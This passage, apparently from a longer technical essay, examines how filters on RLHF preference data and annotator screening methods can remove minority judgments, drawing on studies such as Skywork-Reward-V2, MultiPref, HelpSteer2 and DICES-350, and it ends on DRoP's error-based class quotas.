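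An 80–20 split is a realistic example, since two random people would agree on such a question 68% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labelers. It is less realistic to assume that annotators are drawn at random from the public. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, a small group of PhD students annotated the data, and the developers removed 15% of the samples because the students could not reach a consensus. A view that 20% of the public holds might be missing from such a group before any filter runs.

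### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets for which they had each annotator's judgments. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

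Three of the researchers sorted small samples of the contested pairs by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
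| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements, so a developer who discards contested pairs to remove mistakes will mostly discard pairs that annotators disagreed about for other reasons. Many of these disagreements are low-stakes, such as how long an answer should be. But MultiPref also includes many disputes about refusals. In one pair, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other lists some. An agreement filter would remove many such borderline cases. HelpSteer2 has almost none of these disputes, perhaps because MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests.

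According to Zhang and colleagues, the original release of HelpSteer2, with about 10,000 samples, left out samples on which annotators strongly disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues that developers should publish individual judgments, notes that this release also gave only the annotators' mean scores. A later update added the individual judgments.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, predicted ratings from 1 to 5. Its ratings for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the average difference was 1.34 points, much like that for pairs with an agreed winner.

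Training on every judgment instead of the majority label did not solve this. On MultiPref, it lowered a Bradley-Terry model's average confidence on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%, but the model still did not distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. A reward model trained on all the judgments on a question would in theory learn the 80–20 split, but in practice it gets only a few judgments per question and has to generalize to new questions. The MultiPref model seems to have become less confident about all pairs.

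### Dropping pairs with a small gap

A margin filter can work as an agreement filter even when each pair has only one label. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 corresponds to 73% predicted agreement, and a gap of 2 to 88%. If the reward model is well calibrated, requiring a gap of at least 1 removes every pair on which more than 27% of people disagree with the majority.

Filtering on average ratings can also treat disagreement between raters as indifference. Suppose three raters score answer A two points above B, and two raters score B three points above A. The average gap is zero, so the filter discards the pair as a tie, even though every rater had a clear preference.

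The usual defense of margin filters is that weak preferences are unreliable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested models only on the stronger preferences. But with only 75 repeated comparisons in all, the difference could be due to chance.

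A model may also learn less from pairs with small reward gaps. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) varied the rewards of the two answers in each pair. Pairs usually worked best when one answer was two standard deviations above the mean reward and the other was two below it. Pairs whose answers were one and two standard deviations above the mean did much worse. These small-gap pairs were uninformative rather than harmful, since no choice of pairs made the model worse than before preference training.

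It is not obvious why pairs with a large rating gap should teach a model more. In the setup of *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), every pair has the same weight in the first DPO update, whatever its rating gap. Raising the required gap from one point to five in that study also left only 1,815 of 148,764 pairs, or about 1.2%.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* does the opposite and keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps. The definition of the gap implies that it is negative when the model prefers the rejected answer. If so, this policy would keep the pairs that a contradiction filter removes.

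### Dropping or flipping contradicted labels

Contradiction filters can suppress a minority view more than agreement filters do. If a reward model has learned an 80–20 split, it gives the majority's answer a reward 1.4 higher, so every minority record on that question has a gap of −1.4. Dropping all records with negative gaps removes the minority view completely, and flipping their labels records each minority judgment as a preference for the majority's answer.

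Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged this gap over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs. They then sorted the pairs into tenths by average gap and trained a new model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on validation data, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training.

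The researchers concluded that these labels were mostly wrong, and GPT-4's judgments seem to support this conclusion. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the human labels in the 500 validation pairs with the highest gaps, but only 16.4% in the 500 with the lowest. However, a sincere minority judgment would look the same in these tests, because it would contradict a model trained on everyone's judgments, probably contradict GPT-4, and make a new model worse at predicting the usual answer.

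Clear-cut safety examples should pass these filters. In one pair with a very large average gap, 9.16, the preferred answer was a refusal to give out a singer's home address. Borderline refusals, such as the one about disciplining a pet, are more likely to have small or negative gaps.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, found that a reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four open preference datasets. They built a new mixture of 170,000 pairs from these datasets and a coding dataset, dropping poor prompts, low-reward answers and pairs whose labels the reward model contradicted. The mixture was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, but gave slightly higher average scores: 54.2 against 54.0 for a Llama model, and 60.5 against 59.6 for a Qwen model.

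The filters also changed the mix of tasks. Requests for information made up 28.5% of the new mixture, down from 48.6% of TuluDPO (or 38% by another count in the same paper), and the models followed instructions less well. Djuhera and colleagues added back 20,000 pairs, including some with weaker prompts, and the averages rose to 56.0 and 62.1. They could repair this loss because they had detected it with a benchmark for following instructions, but none of their 14 benchmarks measures minority preferences.

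### Skywork-Reward-V2

The strongest case for filtering comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which reduced 40 million preference pairs to 26 million in two stages.

1. Human annotators checked fewer than 500,000 pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models labeled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. The researchers trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs and another model on the AI-labeled ones.
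2. For the remaining millions, they kept a label if the gold model agreed with it and either the other reward model or a group of language models did too. They also tried flipping the labels of discarded pairs.

In a test on an early version of the data, reward models trained on unfiltered pairs averaged 72.2 on a set of benchmarks. Filtering raised the average to 79.0, and adding flipped pairs raised it to 83.0. Without human guidance, the same two steps raised the average to only 74.2 and then 74.5. The final 8-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open reward model, including models with 70 billion parameters, on all seven benchmarks.

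The researchers also asked people to judge samples of the kept and flipped pairs. The table shows how often they agreed with the filter's decision.

| Model used as the filter | Kept labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
| Model trained on AI labels | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

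These figures are impressive, particularly for flipped labels, where a filter that only reflected its own quirks should have done badly. They are good evidence that many labels in open datasets are wrong by most people's standards. The second stage also posed little direct threat to recorded minority opinions, because Liu and colleagues had moved all pairs with human labels into the first stage. Most of the labels it flipped came from AI systems.

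### Whose agreement the figures measure

The agreement test could not have shown whether minority preferences had been lost. Liu and colleagues do not describe the raters' backgrounds or say how many people judged each pair. They had labeled each pair by how controversial it was, but they report only one agreement rate for all kept pairs and one for all flipped pairs.

A more basic problem is that removing a minority view raises the agreement rate. If 20% of people dissent and 20% of labels record their view, a randomly chosen rater agrees with a randomly chosen label 68% of the time. If every label records the majority view, agreement rises to 80%. A filter that removes the minority view therefore scores 12 percentage points higher on agreement than one that preserves it.

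An agreement rate of 86% can occur even when filtering has removed many minority preferences. Suppose people are unanimous on half of the kept pairs and split 72–28 on the other half. If every label follows the majority, a random rater agrees with the labels 86% of the time, even though the labels on half the pairs no longer reflect the view of 28% of people. Detecting this would have required raters from identified groups and separate agreement rates for each group, before and after filtering.

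Automated tests that use a language model as a judge have a similar weakness. When Zhang and colleagues ran such a judge on MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that annotators disagreed about and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. An assistant trained to reflect both sides would lose points whenever the judge preferred a one-sided answer. The researchers recommend removing contested items from general benchmarks, which would make the scores fairer, but the benchmarks would then no longer measure how assistants handle contested questions.

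### Training on the disagreement

Developers can keep every judgment and train on it instead of filtering. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with several alternatives in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. After screening out about a quarter of their recruits, they had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts, with about three raters per answer. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models on each version. The table shows the average change in the toxicity of the models' answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini.

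| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Raters differed at least slightly on 85.3% of the answers, so the full-agreement version contained only about 260 answers. Its poor result may reflect a lack of data. The amount of data can't explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both give one rating per answer. But an average keeps some of the dissent. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1 but the rounded average is 2.

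However, lower toxicity doesn't mean the models represented minorities better. Men in the study rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, so a model that became more cautious moved closer to some raters and further from others.

When each pair has only one label, a developer can estimate the disagreement. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model judge each pair 10 times and turned the votes into a margin:

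m = |v − 5| / 5

Here v is the number of votes for the first answer. A 10–0 vote gives m = 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6, and a tie gives 0. They then trained a reward model with the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m),

where σ is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a reward gap into a probability. The larger the margin, the further apart the model has to push the two rewards. When the rewards are equal, a unanimous pair pulls on the model about 1.5 times as hard as an evenly split one.

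Three annotators estimated how 10 people would split on each of 150 pairs, to provide a test of this regularization. With regularization, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The largest gain was on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people in many countries, where the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.66. It fell slightly on two other datasets. Each dataset contributed only 25 pairs, so the results for individual datasets are uncertain.

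A more basic limit is that a contested pair keeps its single recorded label, and the margin only reduces that label's influence relative to others. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's votes may misrepresent groups of users, and that the method doesn't settle how to represent minority views fairly. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, 2025) instead sets margins by asking which of two preferences is stronger. This improved a model's answers, but there was a trade-off between writing good answers and telling good answers from bad ones.

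Distributional reward models predict a range of rewards for each answer. Zhang and colleagues propose a version that gives each answer's reward a mean and a variance, where a high variance indicates that people disagree about the answer. They trained it to predict how often annotators would call a pair of answers a tie, a slight preference or a strong preference.

On MultiPref, this model picked the preferred answer about as often as a standard model did (66.4% against 66.3%). Given one strongly contested pair and one agreed pair, it ranked the contested pair as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so this ability is modest. A different distributional model ranked such pairs correctly 64.8% of the time on HelpSteer2 but was about two points less accurate at picking the preferred answer.

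These models need richer labels than choices between two answers, because choices alone can't determine the variance. If every mean and standard deviation doubled, the predicted choices would stay the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels to solve this problem. A single mean and variance also can't describe raters split into two opposing groups. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict a distribution with several peaks, and it does so more often for answers on which human ratings diverge.

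A developer who detects disagreement may still discard it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove contested pairs or handle them specially, but removing them would turn the distributional model into another agreement filter. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that few papers try to make a language model's answers match the spread of human values.

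### Keeping the pairs a general model gets wrong

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, reverse the contradiction filter. They start with a general reward model and preference pairs from one country. In the basic version, they discard the pairs on which the general model agrees with the country's annotators and keep those it gets wrong. They then train the model on the kept pairs, giving each a weight of

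W = min( e^((r_chosen − r_rejected) / β), 1 ),

where the rewards come from the general model and β controls how fast the weight falls. With β = 1, a preference to which the general model gives a 40% chance has a weight of 0.67. At 20% the weight is 0.25, and at 5% it is 0.05.

Tests of the method used PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and two general reward models, OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3. The table shows average accuracy in percent. "Distinctive pairs" are test pairs that the general OpenAssistant model gets wrong.

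| Training data | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, distinctive pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6 | 0 | 62.6 |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1 | 27.4 | 62.9 |
| Filter only | 46.9 | 63.0 | 39.1 |
| Weights only | 61.1 | 18.2 | 63.0 |
| Filter and weights, basic | 62.7 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 | 61.8 |

Filtering alone performed very poorly. The model saw only pairs it had previously misjudged and apparently learned to reverse itself, much as classifiers did after training on only the hardest comments. Weighting prevented this. With OpenAssistant, the basic combination of filtering and weighting was slightly more accurate overall than training on all the country's pairs and 13 points more accurate on the distinctive ones. The tuned version had the best overall accuracy, but its looser filter also kept some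 pairs the general model got right, and most of the gain on distinctive pairs disappeared.

The choice of pairs mattered as well as their number. With the same weights, a random set of the same size gave 60.3% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for the chosen set. For Tülu 3, however, the combination did worse than using all the pairs.

In another test, the researchers compared OpenAssistant's rewards with the answers people in each country gave to opinion surveys. Average similarity across four countries rose from 83.0 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale. The researchers had chosen countries where the method already worked well on PRISM, but even so, the score for Australia fell slightly.

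The weights also suppress the strongest dissent, because a sincere view that most outsiders reject gets the same low weight as an error. Oh and colleagues argue that a preference is more often an error when the general model assigns it a very low probability, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) shows that people do sometimes rate an identical answer very differently on two occasions.

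Both this method and *PAFO* (2026) require knowing which group each annotator belongs to. *PAFO* first trains a reward model on everyone's data, then continues training it on a minority group's data. The choice of group matters because countries contain minorities too. If 20% of Chilean annotators disagree with the rest, a single reward model for Chile can override their preferences, just as a global model overrides Chile's.

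## Telling a minority annotator from a careless one

Agreement and margin filters discard individual judgments. Developers also discard every label from some annotators, to remove people who click through a paid task without reading it. But someone who reads every item and disagrees with most other annotators can get the same score as someone who reads nothing.

### Three ways to check an annotator

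One common check is agreement with the other annotators. Developers often measure it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two sets of labels match, and p_e is the share that would match by chance, given how often each answer appears in each set. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it should answer correctly. It works less well if the "right" answer is an opinion. Slyman and colleagues tested FairDeDup on *FACET* (2023), a photograph collection whose developers admitted only annotators with high accuracy on a training set. They expected this to exclude people with "consistent bias". If the task were to judge what is offensive, the same rule would exclude anyone who consistently disagreed with whoever labeled the training set.

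The third check is self-consistency. The developer repeats some questions later and compares each person's two answers. *ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging annotators this way because doing so keeps unusual but self-consistent views that outlier detection might remove.

Suppose four people judge twice whether six comments are harmful, and the majority answers are N N N N Y Y.

| Annotator | First answers | Repeat answers | Matches with majority | Kappa with majority | Matches with own first answers |
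|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | N N N N Y Y | N N N Y Y Y | 6 of 6 | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Consistent dissenter | Y Y N N Y N | Y Y N N Y N | 3 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| Random clicker | N Y Y N N Y | Y Y N N Y Y | 3 of 6 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| Always "no" | N N N N N N | N N N N N N | 4 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

The last three people have the same kappa. If the dissenter also called the third comment harmful, their kappa would fall to −0.2, below both clickers. The repeated questions separate the dissenter from the random clicker, but not from the person who always answers "no". To catch that person, the developer needs an attention check whose right answer is "yes".

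Six repeats are too few in practice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend at least 15 to 20 per annotator, with at least 20 other items in between. If annotators must answer consistently on at least 12 of 15 yes/no repeats, a random clicker would pass 1.8% of the time, and someone who repeats 90% of their judgments would pass 94% of the time. The cost is modest. In one of their examples, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

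### What happens when developers remove known spammers

Testing a screening method requires data from people already known to be careless, but developers usually delete that data. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found only two usable datasets among the 22 they considered. One is DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Earlier quality checks had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other is a survey of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, in which 207 people answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 of them were spammers.

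The researchers ranked annotators by three scores and removed the lowest-scoring ones. The first was an annotator's average kappa with the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model in which annotator j gives the true answer with probability θ_j and otherwise answers out of personal habit, such as always choosing "no". MACE assumes that each item has one true answer, so it can account for persistent dissent only through a low θ_j.

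On the Mechanical Turk survey, none of the scores classified people as spammers or non-spammers more accurately than keeping everyone, which is right for 81% of them. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE were more accurate than keeping everyone only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and were most accurate at 2 to 4%. When more than about 5% were removed, every method moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators. CrowdTruth also quickly reduced the variety of opinion.

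A 5% limit means removing about 6 people from DICES-350 and 10 from the survey. Even if all of them were spammers, at least two thirds of the spammers would remain. Agreement screening mild enough to spare dissenters therefore can't remove most of the spammers developers want it to catch.

Fleisig and colleagues found that most real spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. In simulations, most of the methods caught random clickers much better than they caught people who always gave the most common answer. Self-consistency checks are also limited, because spammers who repeat one answer pass them.

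### Whose judgments the majority label leaves out

Agreement screening would do less harm if nearly all careful annotators agreed with the majority label. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label on eight tasks, using kappa. For "disgust" in a set of Reddit comments, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. For positive or negative sentiment in another dataset, agreement was also very low for over 450 of the 1,481 annotators.

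Some of these annotators may have been careless, and kappa is unstable when a label is rare. A later paper by the same researchers reports that annotators applied each of six emotion labels in the Reddit data to only 1.6 to 4.0% of comments on average. Each person labeled about 2,400 comments, so a kappa for disgust may depend on a few dozen positive labels. But each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority label, which makes agreement look higher than it is.

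In the sentiment data, average kappa was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26), but it can still matter for screening. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, discarding everyone below 0.3 would remove about 32% of White annotators and 40% of Black annotators.

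In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against using consensus to measure quality. They reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. In their view, developers treat annotators as interchangeable sensors that measure one true value with some noise, so the developers' statistical models classify differences of opinion as errors. They also argue that workers with insecure incomes give the answers they think the client wants, because disagreement may cost them pay.

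If that is right, agreement screening can reduce dissent even when no one is removed, because workers who expect to be dropped for unusual answers can stop giving them. A retention ratio calculated from the recorded labels would not show this loss. However, the review interprets themes across many studies and doesn't estimate how often this happens. Its argument is also weaker for tasks with verifiable answers, where an unusual answer is usually wrong.

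### Tracing disagreement to groups

If a group of annotators shares an unusual pattern of answers, carelessness is a less likely explanation. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, look for such patterns with a measure of polarization. They start at the most common rating, move outward in both directions, and find the largest rise in share from one rating to the next. Polarization is that rise divided by the share of the most common rating. Suppose the shares of annotators choosing ratings 1 to 5 are 40, 10, 5, 10 and 35%. The largest rise is from 10 to 35%, so polarization is 25/40 ≈ 0.63. If the ratings have a single peak, the share never rises on the way out and polarization is 0.

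If all the low ratings came from women and all the high ones from men, polarization within each group would be near 0, and gender would explain the split. The researchers compare polarization within a group with the average for random groups of the same size. They average the results over many comments instead of pooling the ratings, because pooling can hide a division. For example, if women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, each group's pooled ratings have two peaks.

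They applied the method to four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. Race or ethnicity had a statistically significant effect in three of them, and gender in two. Some groups were very small. The largest effect, for transgender annotators, came from a sample of only 31. The direction of the effects is also unclear. They interpret a positive score as disagreement with other groups, but their formula gives a positive score when a group is more divided internally than random groups are.

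The researchers could not attribute some polarization to any group. In the two datasets with about five or six annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarized in every possible subset of three or more people. This may only be because too few people rated the comment, since five ratings may not include three that are equal or adjacent. The researchers estimate that 20 annotators per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable result, far more than most datasets have. Their method also works on whole datasets, so a developer can use it to detect that a group disagrees systematically, but not to rule out carelessness by a particular annotator.

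*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses group membership to estimate each annotator's competence. It changes MACE so that each item has a separate true answer for each group. A Black annotator who agrees with other Black annotators then counts as competent, even if they all disagree with everyone else. In simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in the minority group, NUTMEG's competence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

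The simulation suited the model because members of a group never sincerely disagreed and careless annotators clicked at random. But Fleisig and colleagues found that real spammers are often repetitive. The model also needs a group label for each annotator, and a person who disagrees with their own group still looks incompetent.

### The argument that many ratings are not preferences

Protecting dissent assumes that annotators hold the views they record. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer quite differently months later. People also form opinions on the spot that depend on how a question is worded.

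Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in two datasets used to study human preferences. In the PRISM conversations, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

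If some annotators answer carelessly, keeping every rating can hurt the minority it is supposed to protect. Suppose 70 annotators have real views, which split 56 to 14, and another 30 answer at random, splitting 15 to 15. The recorded vote is 71 to 29, which makes dissent look more common than it is, and more than half of the dissenting votes are random. A model trained on those votes would learn the minority's actual view poorly.

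Their headline result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. But the filter did not use repeated questions. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (average variance of random sets of that person's ratings).

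They then compared annotators below the median with those above it. Someone who rates nearly every self-harm prompt 90 scores as consistent, while someone who rates a question about staying safe 10 and a request for methods 95 scores as inconsistent, even if they would give both prompts exactly the same ratings again. The measure therefore partly captures how finely people distinguish between prompts on one theme.

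The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points. Less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and a person's average rating was −0.65). Random clicking could explain this, since random ratings average about 50 and would pull down a higher average. Or these annotators may sincerely believe that fewer requests are harmful, in which case the filter would remove one side of a real disagreement.

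The 18.6% figure for changed majorities has a similar problem. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the result for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, but the two counts add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150, so the figure may combine both comparisons. The researchers also didn't test a random half of the annotators, which would probably change some close votes too.

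It is uncertain whether the filter removed more people from some demographic groups. Race, gender, age, income, politics and other traits explained little of the variation in inconsistency among 97 annotators. But the estimated difference for Black annotators was 0.031 with a standard error of 0.039, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.11. Annotators' scores otherwise varied with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a difference that large would put most Black annotators in the half the filter removes. Ghafouri and colleagues did not report how many people from each group were in that half.

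The repeated and reworded questions are better evidence than the filter. They justify distrusting some ratings, particularly those that swing wildly on trivial content, but not discarding half the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear divide between good and bad annotators, and they recommend reviewing flagged people before excluding them. They also warn that an annotator may be consistent but answering a different question, for example taking "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative". Whether their filter would improve a reward model remains untested.

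### Keeping the most attentive users

Chatbot companies also collect preferences by showing users two answers and asking which is better. They can't easily plant attention checks or repeat questions, because the users write the prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with a stronger and a weaker model. An attentive user should usually prefer the stronger model's answer, while a careless one should choose each about equally often. If p is the share of all people who would prefer the stronger model's answer, user j chooses it with probability

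1/2 + η_j (p − 1/2),

where η_j is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If p is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 90% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it 58% of the time. Cai and Li estimate η_j from each user's past choices and keep the 80% of users with the highest estimates.

The table shows how often answers from a model trained with DPO beat those of the original model. In the "two types" setting, 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98 and the rest 0.2. In the "mixed" setting, attentiveness varies continuously around an average of 0.75.

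| Source of prompts | Users | Trained on all users | Trained on top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two types | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Mixed | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two types | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mixed | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in all four settings, despite leaving less data. However, Cai and Li simulated all the users, usually 400 of them with 50 choices each. Attentive choices followed the scores of a single reward model, and careless ones were random. In the "two types" setting, the filter also kept a share of users exactly equal to the share who were attentive.

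The experiment shows that the method can find users who choose at random when all the other users agree. It included no dissenters, so it can't show what happens to them. For the pair of models used in the table, attentive users chose the stronger one 98% of the time. A real user who carefully chose the weaker model's answer in 30% of comparisons, perhaps because it was shorter, would get an attentiveness of about 0.42. The filter would probably remove that user along with the careless ones, so in practice it is another form of agreement screening.

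### Predicting each annotator's label

Developers can also keep the annotators and train a model to predict how each of them would label an example. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) did this with BERT. Most of the network is shared and learns to represent the text, while each annotator has a separate final layer trained on their own labels. Developers can use the separate predictions or combine them by majority vote.

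Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, instead give a single model the comment and a written description of the annotator, including demographics and survey answers about their experience of online content. The model then predicts that person's rating of the comment from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The table compares both approaches with training on one combined label. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well a classifier finds the positive class.

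| Data and method | Labels per annotator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, 18 separate layers | 4,807 on average | F1 of 59.5 on the majority label, against 57.3 |
| Emotions, 82 separate layers | 2,371 on average | Higher F1 on 2 of 6 emotions |
| Emotions, 53 separate layers | Over 1,000 each | Higher F1 on 4 of 6 emotions |
| Offensive comments, written descriptions | 20 | Average error of 0.69 on individual ratings, against 0.88 |

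Separate layers need many labels from each person, apparently more than 1,000 when the positive class is rare. Even with that many, the gains on emotions were small enough to be due to chance. To reach that number, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues left out the 29 of 82 annotators who had contributed least, so this approach can itself discard people. Training a fully separate model for each annotator did worse on hate speech, with an F1 of 53.5, because many of those models had too little data.

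Written descriptions work with only 20 labels per person because the model can learn from other people with similar backgrounds and experiences. Demographic details alone and survey answers alone each reduced the average error to 0.79. Giving the model only an identity number for each annotator raised the error slightly, to 0.92. But the model predicts what someone with a given description would probably say, so a person who disagrees with similar people may still get the prediction for the group, and 20 labels provide little evidence to correct it.

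A model with a separate layer for each annotator still includes the careless ones, and a majority vote over its predictions gives them the same weight as everyone else. The developer can check for them without repeating questions by holding back some of each person's labels and testing whether that person's layer can predict them. This should distinguish a consistent dissenter, whose labels should be predictable from the text, from someone who clicks at random. Someone who always answers "no" would be the most predictable of all, so the developer would still need an attention check.

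## Quotas, matching constraints and audits

How well a developer can protect a rare group depends largely on what they know about the data. If they have labels for the group, they can set a quota. If they have only a collection of safe or harmful examples, they can rank the rest of the data by its effect on those examples. With neither, they can only keep a diverse set of data and hope that it includes the group.

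### Quotas based on error rates

When every example has a class label, the developer can decide how many examples to keep from each class and then prune at random within the class. DRoP sets these quotas from the model's error rates. Vysogorets and colleagues designed it after finding that pruning by popular scores can remove whole classes.

The reasoning uses the earlier toy model of two equally common classes on a line. The easy class follows a bell curve centered at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class follows one centered at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier assigns everything to the right of a threshold t to the hard class, so its error rates are

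easy class: Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

hard class: Φ(t − 1)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The threshold with the lowest total error, which gave the earlier error rates of 4.8% and 12.1%, lies where the two curves cross, at about −0.17.

Moving the threshold to the left lowers the hard class's error rate and raises the easy class's, so the worse of the two is lowest when they are equal. That requires (1 + t) / 0.5 = 1 − t, which gives t = −1/3 and an error rate of 9.1% for both classes. There, the easy class's curve is exactly twice as high as the hard class's, because each center is 4/3 of its class's standard deviation away and the easy class's curve is half as wide. If the hard class has twice as many examples, the curves scaled by class size cross at that point, and ordinary training puts the threshold there. The developer should therefore keep twice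 as many examples of the hard class. This raises the average error from 8.5% to 9.1%.

A neural network has no such simple spreads to measure, so DRoP uses error rates in their place:

1. Train a preliminary model on all the data and measure its error rate e_k on held-out examples of each class k.
2. Set the share of class k to keep at d_k = d × e_k / ē, where d is the overall keep fraction and ē is the average error rate, weighted by class size.
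3. If d_k exceeds 1, keep the whole class and divide the surplus among the other classes in proportion to their error rates.
4. Prune at random within each class.

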